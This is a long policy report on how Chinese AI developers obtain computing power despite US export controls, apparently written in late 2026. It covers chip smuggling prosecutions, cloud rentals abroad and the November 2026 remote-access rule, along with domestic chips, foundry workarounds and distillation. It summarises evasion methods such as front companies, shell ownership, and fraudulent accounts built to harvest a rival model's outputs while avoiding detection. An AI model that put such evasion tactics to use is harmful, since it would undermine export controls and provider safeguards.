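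Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and describes its business as legitimate and lawful, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. The dollar figures come from press reports. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mentions an October 2025 investigation that claimed Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China.

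The same article cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission. If both accounts are true, the listing stopped much less than its name suggests, and the US government knew about at least some of the exceptions.

### How much gets through

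The cases show that smuggling can be large, but their sums measure different things and can't simply be added together.

| Case | Published figure | What it measures | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | Servers that the front company bought | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Super Micro | At least $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in about three weeks | As above |
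| Earthmade | Over $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | Owner arrested |
| Taiwan | 130 servers | 74 exported, 56 stopped | Nine people charged |
| Megaspeed | About $2 billion | Press claim about chips moved to China | No charges |
| Thailand | About $170 million | 750 servers ordered | Three people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Over $50 million | Nvidia products and cash seized | A company and its owner pleaded guilty; two men in custody |

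In the Thai case, the Justice Department alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to order servers meant for China, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. In an American investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston company and its owner admitted smuggling, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. According to the joint statement of November 2026, six American investigations have a total of 17 defendants and involve alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

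Prosecutions undercount smuggling because they include only the networks that investigators found. They may also overstate it where an allegation later fails in court. According to a press estimate meant to cover the whole trade, Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in passing and doesn't explain how it was calculated.

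The Super Micro indictment offers a rough check on that estimate. The $510 million allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 is about half of the $1 billion, and the two periods partly overlap. Either one network supplied a very large part of the trade in those weeks or the estimate is too low. An underestimate seems more likely, because people who estimate a hidden trade usually miss some of it.

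Dollar figures can be turned into approximate numbers of chips. The 27 Earthmade servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each held eight H100s, a common arrangement. At that price:

- $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips.
- $510 million would buy about 14,500 chips.
- $1 billion would buy about 28,000 chips.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The Earthmade shipments also included consumer graphics cards, and the Super Micro servers included newer and more expensive chips. But a B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so a buyer who pays up to 2.3 times as much still gets at least as much computing power per dollar.

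Even the smallest of these numbers is more than a weapons laboratory with modest needs would require. The largest would be enough for a big training cluster if a single developer got all the chips. The charges contain little information about how the chips were divided among buyers. China's leading developers would benefit much less from twenty-eight thousand chips if they were spread over a hundred companies.

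The prices Chinese buyers paid would show how badly they want these chips, but the cases contain little information about those prices. The $7.6 million in the Earthmade order is what an American manufacturer charged, and the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is what the front company paid. According to bank records in the Earthmade indictment, the company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping firms. Those payments are closer to the buyers' end of the trade, but the markup can't be calculated without knowing how many servers they covered. Taiwanese prosecutors speak of "enormous profit" but give no value for the shipments.

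The share of China's computing power that comes from smuggling is also uncertain, mainly because the total is uncertain. That total includes American chips that companies bought before a rule covered them, chips sold under licence and Chinese-made chips, all of differing ages and speeds. No court case provides the total, so the two used here are hypothetical. If smugglers kept up the reported rate of $1 billion a quarter for a year and delivered about 114,000 chips, those chips would make up 23% of a total equivalent to 500,000 H100s, but less than 6% of a total equivalent to 2 million.

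Prosecutions also come too late to take back the computing power. They may deter other smugglers, but the buyer in China usually keeps the chips. Two Chinese nationals whom American prosecutors charged in August 2025 had allegedly been exporting chips since October 2022, the month of the first controls. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators pieced together such cases from shipping and payment records months or years afterward. Because the computing needs of leading models grow so quickly, a buyer who has used a chip for two years has already gotten much of its value for training them.

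## Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in Indonesia by signing a contract with a data-centre operator. It sends its data and programs to the chips and gets back a trained model, without the front companies or false packing lists used to smuggle chips. Until November 2026 this seemed lawful, so the company had little to fear from American prosecutors.

### Why renting was lawful

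The legal basis for renting computing power abroad was a 2009 advisory opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated computing capacity as a service outside the export regulations. BIS later added the 2022 and 2023 chip controls to the same regulations, so the opinion seemed to apply to rented AI chips as well.

In May 2025, according to Mondaq, BIS told suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre would train AI models for companies headquartered in China, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that did such training could be put on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. But BIS did not forbid ordinary commercial training. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register made some chip licences for China conditional on the recipient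 screening its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

By August 2026, BIS's enforcement arm was reviewing how Chinese AI companies access Nvidia chips abroad. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes two lists, one of countries with black markets that send chips into China and one of countries where Chinese firms use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because renting the chips was still legal. The review began soon after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A White House official had accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of accessing them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

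### The known deals

Press reports describe a few rentals in some detail, and *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) collects several of them. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. In December 2025, the internet company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider, Datasection, for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

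The 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s. The press estimate of chips smuggled over three months is equivalent to roughly 28,000 H100s. That estimate is probably low, and Tencent loses access to the rented chips when the contract ends, but one lawful contract still seems to have supplied computing power on the same scale as several months of smuggling.

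The total amount rented is unknown. Data-centre companies that buy the chips rarely name their Chinese clients, according to The Next Web, and the clients avoid dealing with them directly even though the rules allowed the arrangement. Alibaba uses chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, but deals with Megaspeed through a shell company in Singapore. The shell company belongs to a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owns.

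The total appears to be large. The chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated on a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned computing power on contracts of five to seven years.

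A renter also has to get its training data to the chips. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown training data to Malaysia in suitcases full of hard drives. Sending 1,000 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about three months. A flight can be much faster, and it costs almost nothing compared with the rent on thousands of chips.

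Renting chips only partly replaces owning them. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require local chips, while remote chips are good enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. A military user could therefore train a model abroad, copy the weights home and run them on whatever chips it has at home.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

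The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so BIS can still revise it after the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Commerce had earlier shelved its own drafts, and BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written this rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided.

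Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is so, which means a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS reviews applications case by case.

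The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 B200s could rent 300 of them to a Chinese company without crossing it. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access restricted companies receive, which suggests that two Chinese customers renting 200 B200s each would together put the operator over the limit.

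National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips. The known deals far exceed the threshold, assuming INF Tech's Blackwell chips have the same total processing performance (TPP) as the B200.

| Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12.0 million | Just over 1 |
| 334 B200s | 12.0 million | Just over 1 |
| INF Tech: about 2,300 Blackwell chips | 82.8 million | 6.9 |
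| Tencent: 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

An operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, and a digital connection is enough to link them.

The supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the centre's customers. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

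These checks should expose an arrangement like Alibaba's if the shell company discloses its owners, but they are less useful against a customer that lies. In the smuggling cases, one company's false statement was enough to get servers shipped, and a false statement about ownership could similarly let a customer rent computing power. The presumption of knowledge mainly keeps customers from withholding ownership information, which is easier than lying about it.

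Even an honest customer may be working for someone else. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A chip supplier may therefore have to learn about a company three contracts away that does no business with the supplier or the data centre.

An operator needs authorisation if it later starts using installed chips to provide the restricted access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement, which applies even to American-owned operators and to operators that had no part in importing the chips.

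Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. That threat should worry an operator that needs new chips every year much more than one that has all the chips it wants and a five-year contract with a Chinese customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

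Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts a user sees, are exempt only if the data centre provides the computing power exclusively for them and BIS receives a report. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses rely on recommendations, but it is hard to police because the same chips can also train a language model. Tan reports that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they could.

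The rule also now requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. When it reviews an application, BIS considers how well the country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in these countries without this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. These companies would still need authorisation to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese customer.

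Governments that host the data centres also face pressure. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

The rule also sets stricter conditions on foreign factories making advanced chips for Chinese designers. Its preamble says the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, a claim that affects past deals more than future ones.

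### What the rule leaves open

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Tencent could in principle rent 15,000 B200s in Texas without triggering the new requirement. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent in the United States but mostly prefer third countries, where the US government has less legal and practical ability to collect intelligence on them. Patel described ByteDance in early 2025 as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

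If renting abroad becomes difficult, some Chinese companies may accept that a different government can watch them. The restriction would then not reduce their computing power. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would do little to prevent this. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), American cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

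Rentals below the threshold also remain possible. A company with 333 B200s would need about 45 months to do the training that Tencent's 15,000 could do in one month, if both clusters worked equally efficiently. That is too slow to compete with the largest developers, but a laboratory building a specialised military system may need no more than 333 chips.

A company could also rent just under the threshold from several unconnected operators. Seven such contracts would replace INF Tech's 2,300 chips, but Tencent would need 46. Splitting a rental this way works much better for running finished models than for training new ones, because each copy of a model can answer users without contacting the others, whereas chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. Operators that connected their sites for joint training might also turn them into linked data centres.

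The rule doesn't cover data centres that use only Chinese chips. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on exporting the weights of advanced models, so a Chinese company that trains a model abroad can copy it home without needing a licence specifically for exporting its weights.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets its powers over civilian exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns the movement of items. The new rule is written in the same terms, requiring licences for exports, re-exports and transfers. It treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the host country, even if the chips stay in the same rack. WilmerHale says BIS appears to be claiming power over a service that foreign companies provide, and doubts whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

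BIS has a stronger case for restricting rentals of newly exported chips than of chips already installed abroad. Tan, writing six months before the rule, thought BIS could already limit rentals abroad by attaching conditions to chip exports. An operator in Malaysia would have to accept those conditions to get next year's chips. It is harder to argue that giving a new customer remote access to a chip counts as transferring it when the operator bought the chip in 2024 without such a condition.

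Statements in Congress could help anyone who challenges the rule. In the House debate of January 2026, Representative Amo of Rhode Island said that US laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access over a network (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Courts often give little weight to what legislators say years after a statute passed, but they may give more to BIS's own support for the bill Amo was defending.

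The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to controlled items and penalize violations, but it would not by itself ban any rental. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy. Under this definition, the chips don't have to be abroad, so BIS could also regulate rentals from data centres on US soil.

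The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, which had held a companion bill by Senator David McCormick since December 2025. The House bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. An earlier version had also passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

Similar provisions may become law by another route. The White House added language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had approved attaching the act to the annual defence bill. The act's chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for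 half a century, but it still had to vote on this one.

### The case for and against controlling rentals

The simplest argument for cloud controls is consistency. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that anyone who can't buy a chip shouldn't be able to rent it.

Supporters also argue that rentals weaken the American government's bargaining position. Washington has used chip licences in negotiations with Beijing, partly to keep American access to Chinese rare earth minerals. A licence to buy H200s is less attractive to a company that can already rent the more advanced B200s. Tan adds that the authority to restrict rentals could serve as a threat even if BIS never used it.

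But opponents of restrictions can argue that the threat to cut off access works only once. As long as Chinese companies depend on foreign data centres, the United States can cut them off in a crisis, and acting early gives them time to build an alternative. This argument has some force, because an operator in Malaysia can close an account in an afternoon, whereas a chip sold to a company in Shanghai keeps working after relations break down. However, closing an account doesn't take away the models the customer has already trained, and those may be what Washington most wanted to prevent.

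Rentals appear to have been a major source of computing power, although some may have been too small to train a new frontier model. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adapt it with a little extra training) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent's contract is more than six times as large, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

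Controls on rentals might also push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips, because checking customers costs money and turning them away costs even more. Nvidia has warned that after losing the Chinese market "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". The danger seems limited for now, because Tan finds that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. It would increase with their production, which an operator choosing equipment for the next ten years may already take into account.

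Some argue that the United States learns more about Chinese AI by letting Chinese companies use American clouds, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. This argument supports allowing rentals in Virginia more strongly than rentals in Johor, Malaysia. If Chinese companies choose third countries partly to avoid American surveillance, the rentals that the new rule restricts probably yield the least intelligence.

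Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. GAO has found BIS already stretched by checking physical exports, so cloud providers would have to do most of the vetting of renters. They would have to detect renters who use shell companies or hide their location with VPNs, and they would lose revenue each time they caught and rejected one. Host countries also have reasons to object, since they would lose business and have to accept American rules about data centers on their own territory. China might retaliate, as it did in 2025 when the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies.

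### Early responses

There is little public evidence of how Chinese renters have reacted. Most of the early reaction has come from governments, suppliers and lawyers. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track where Nvidia's chips are.

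Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might do this simply to keep clear records. But if it also disconnects the sites from each other, it may be able to keep several groups of Chinese customers, each just below the threshold.

The first real test should come with the deadline of 17 February 2027, when operators that have been renting thousands of chips to Chinese companies will have to apply for licences, reduce those services or risk losing future shipments. If BIS grants most of the licences, Chinese companies will keep their computing power and the US government will gain a list of who has it. If BIS refuses them, large renters will have to look for data centres in the United States, smuggled chips or Chinese-made chips.

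## Replacing foreign compute with domestic chips, efficiency and distillation

A Chinese developer that loses access to rented foreign chips can train on Chinese chips, find methods that need less computing power, or train its model on the outputs of a better model. Export officials have much less control over these routes because none of them requires a restricted chip.

### How many chips China can make

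Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, aims to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, because of orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

When Huawei announced the 950 series in September 2025, it claimed that each chip could perform 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100 and less than a quarter of a B200's. If the target of 750,000 chips is met, they would on paper supply as much computing power as 379,000 H100s, or eleven contracts the size of Tencent's deal with Datasection. Smugglers would need more than three years to deliver that much at the reported rate of $1 billion a quarter. Tom's Hardware expects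 demand to exceed even the target.

TPP also leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how quickly a model generates text. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for processing a user's request, the first stage of answering it. It designed the 950DT, promised for the last quarter of 2026, for training models and generating their answers. So most of Huawei's output this year is poorly suited to the work that the American rules are chiefly meant to prevent.

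Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX are ByteDance's largest domestic chip suppliers after Huawei, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Iluvatar doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units this year and gave ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use.

Software used to be a serious obstacle because most AI programs are written for Nvidia's CUDA system, but it now seems to matter less for running models. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, a model it had optimised for Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it to cloud customers within hours. This doesn't show that Ascend chips are equally good for training, which puts heavier demands on the links between chips.

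Chinese chips also use more electricity per operation. In April 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, an older model, with a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The Huawei system had about 1.7 times the computing power but drew nearly four times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. The electricity still costs little compared with the chip. Each 910C accounted for about 1.5 kilowatts, so at eight cents per kilowatt-hour it would use about $1,000 of electricity a year, and it sells for roughly $16,000. The inefficiency matters more for a data centre whose grid connection can't be enlarged, since it would get less than half as much computing from the same supply.

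### Machines and memory

Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs). The most advanced foundries print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC makes the 950PR with older machines that need several passes to print the finest layers. The extra passes take time and add errors, so SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC at a comparable level of technology.

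SMIC can partly make up for this by processing more wafers. It reportedly wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two factories. Even if SMIC's yields never improved, a fivefold increase in wafers would give it five times as many chips, and the Chinese government may be willing to subsidise the cost.

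Memory is a more immediate limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that the processor can reach a lot of data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. The United States tightened controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024. The people who spoke to Reuters said that Chinese chipmakers have since relied increasingly on grey-market supplies, typically at several times the price buyers elsewhere pay.

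There is now also a worldwide HBM shortage, and Chinese chip prices have risen sharply.

| Chip | Earlier price | Price reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950DT | A sixth to a third lower in July | Over 250,000 yuan |
| Cambricon 690 | Not given | 20 to 30% above July |

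Comparing the two 950 chips gives an idea of what memory costs. Huawei announced the same computing speed for both, but about two and a half times the memory bandwidth for the 950DT, which costs three times as much. At roughly $37,000, a 950DT costs a little over twice as much per unit of TPP as the H100s in the Earthmade order. The true difference is probably larger, because the Earthmade price included the rest of the server. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is cheaper per unit of TPP than those H100s.

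Huawei says the 950 series uses its own memory technologies, but does not say who manufactures the memory or where. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume in November 2026. If Huawei is still using foreign memory, the controls on HBM may limit its output more than any control on finished chips does. Replacing foreign chips with domestic ones would then depend partly on evading the HBM controls to get memory into China.

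### Chinese designs from foreign foundries

A Chinese company can also design a chip and have a foreign foundry make it. No American seller controls the design, and the foundry's manufacturing equipment is far better than SMIC's. The foundry may still need a US licence if it uses American technology.

Huawei used this route on a large scale after the United States restricted its chip supply in 2020. Investigators found that Huawei's Ascend 910B contained TSMC-made processors that Huawei had obtained through Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery in late 2024. According to the Dutch site Tweakers, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering fining TSMC $1 billion or more.

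Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports a letter in which a House member says Huawei obtained millions of processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon before packaging, this way in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two dies, so even two million would be enough for a million chips, more than Huawei's target for the 950PR this year. This one deception may have supplied far more chips than all the server-smuggling cases combined. It also means that Huawei's past sales overstate what Chinese factories can make.

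The US response was BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which took effect that January. It applies to front-end fabricators and packaging companies. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* defines the former as companies that create the circuits on the wafer and the latter as those that assemble and test the finished chips. Both must presume that a logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a restricted data-centre chip, unless a suitable party attests that it isn't. A trusted designer could provide the attestation, or certain foundries and packagers could do so themselves, for example by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

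The November 2026 rule removes the options that rely on the foundry or packager if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, another country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or one of the five countries with a new licence requirement. According to National Law Review, the foundry then generally needs a licence, wherever the chip is going, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized" by the US government's standards. Holland & Knight says only companies from certain allied countries and Taiwan can qualify as authorized, which excludes Israeli designers.

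It isn't clear how strictly BIS enforced the earlier version of the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce the rule. But BIS tightened the rule in November, whereas it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, so foundries now have good reason to take the foundry rule seriously.

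TSMC appears to be doing so. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which cites Nikkei Asia, the company held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The affected technology is about ten years old and common in phones, televisions and cars, so the rule may inconvenience many designers who have nothing to do with AI.

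The rule should stop a designer that is openly Chinese. A front company in Taiwan that hides its Chinese parent could still try to pass as an authorized designer, as the smugglers' front companies passed as the final users of their servers. But a foundry has fewer customers than a server reseller and works with each of them for months, so it has a better chance of noticing the deception. The rule doesn't affect production at SMIC, which has no incentive to check whether Huawei is approved.

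### Doing more with less compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing power. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, can hold a lot of knowledge but uses only a small part of its network to process each piece of text. Developers also save computation by storing numbers with fewer bits and by choosing training data more carefully.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated these gains in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10,000 units of training compute today would take 5,000 in eight months and 1,250 in two years.

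DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example. According to its technical report, the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Meta had used about 31 million H100 hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and V3 beat that model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek notes that the 2.8 million figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. V3 is also an example of using American chips efficiently, since its training did not depend on Chinese ones.

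Efficiency gains help a restricted actor reach a given level of performance, but its competitors can use the same methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach that level, from a performance effect, which lets each developer get more from the compute it has. If a method halves the compute needed, a company with 2,000 units can do what used to take 4,000, and a rival with 10,000 units can do what used to take 20,000. The rival still has five times as much compute and is more likely to discover new abilities first.

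The leader's advantage would shrink if the smaller developer kept its method secret. DeepSeek published most of its methods, so American companies could adopt them. American companies publish much less, so the smaller developer has to rediscover what they know or learn it from people who change jobs. An efficiency gain would also help the leader less if extra compute stopped improving its models, but training compute keeps growing, which suggests that leading developers don't expect this soon.

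### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. If the teacher's outputs show its reasoning or how it uses software tools, the student can learn to reproduce these too. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

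Distillation can save a developer much of the trial and error that went into the teacher model, but it doesn't replace the rest of training. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had targeted coding, data analysis, reasoning, tool use and computer control. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Moonshot would have collected about 6.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than two thousand times as many. A few billion tokens of excellent answers can improve a model that already has broad knowledge, but the developer still needs the compute to give it that knowledge.

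In a memo to a House committee that month, OpenAI similarly alleged that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier form of this suspicion in 2025, in material published with a *Nature* paper. It said it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on synthetic text, but that some of the web pages it had used contained answers from OpenAI's models.

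The US government made the most serious accusation. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which it had unveiled the week before. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform to "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection". Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand.

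Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). The Chinese government had rejected similar accusations before, attributing the country's progress to its own research and investment and to international cooperation. Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. That is a good objection to the claim that Fable was the main source, but a weaker one to the idea that Moonshot used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, which takes less time.

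Kratsios gave no technical evidence that outsiders could check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but a model can also pick up another model's phrasing from the web, as DeepSeek's explanation suggests. Account records would be stronger evidence, and Anthropic is best placed to have them. But Anthropic competes with Moonshot and supports chip controls, so an independent examination of the records would be more convincing than its own summary.

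If the allegation is true, Moonshot needed both a restricted teacher model and restricted chips to catch up, so K3 would be poor evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American technology. That would strengthen the case for chip controls, but Moonshot's success in obtaining both despite the restrictions would weaken it.

### What the gap between models reveals

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. In January 2026 it calculated that Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the best American scores since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025, cited a similar lag of about four to eight months between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The two figures measure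 different things, but they are related because many of the best open models are Chinese.

The controls could have had a considerable effect even if the lag is only seven months, because AI improves so quickly that a short delay can reflect a large difference in compute. If leading developers double their training compute every six months, as Ansari reports, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same performance every eight months, their effective compute grows by 1/6 + 1/8 = 7/24 of a doubling per month, and doubles about every 3.4 months. A competitor that knows the same algorithms and grows at the same rate, but is seven months behind, has about a quarter of the leader's compute. At four months behind it has a little under half, and at 14 months about a seventeenth.

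This calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that an actor's lag can stay steady even if a restriction denies it most of the compute it wants. Distillation would make the lag shorter than the difference in compute implies, so if Chinese developers have benefited from it, they may have less than a quarter of the leader's compute.

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to less training compute. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. He put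 the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% at most. A company may complain of a shortage to get state support or excuse a disappointing model, but doing so also reveals a weakness to customers and investors.

Chip prices also support this. Chinese buyers pay several times as much as buyers elsewhere for the same HBM, and export controls are the obvious cause of that difference. The worldwide HBM shortage would have made Ascend chips more expensive even without the controls, but it doesn't explain why Chinese buyers pay more than others.

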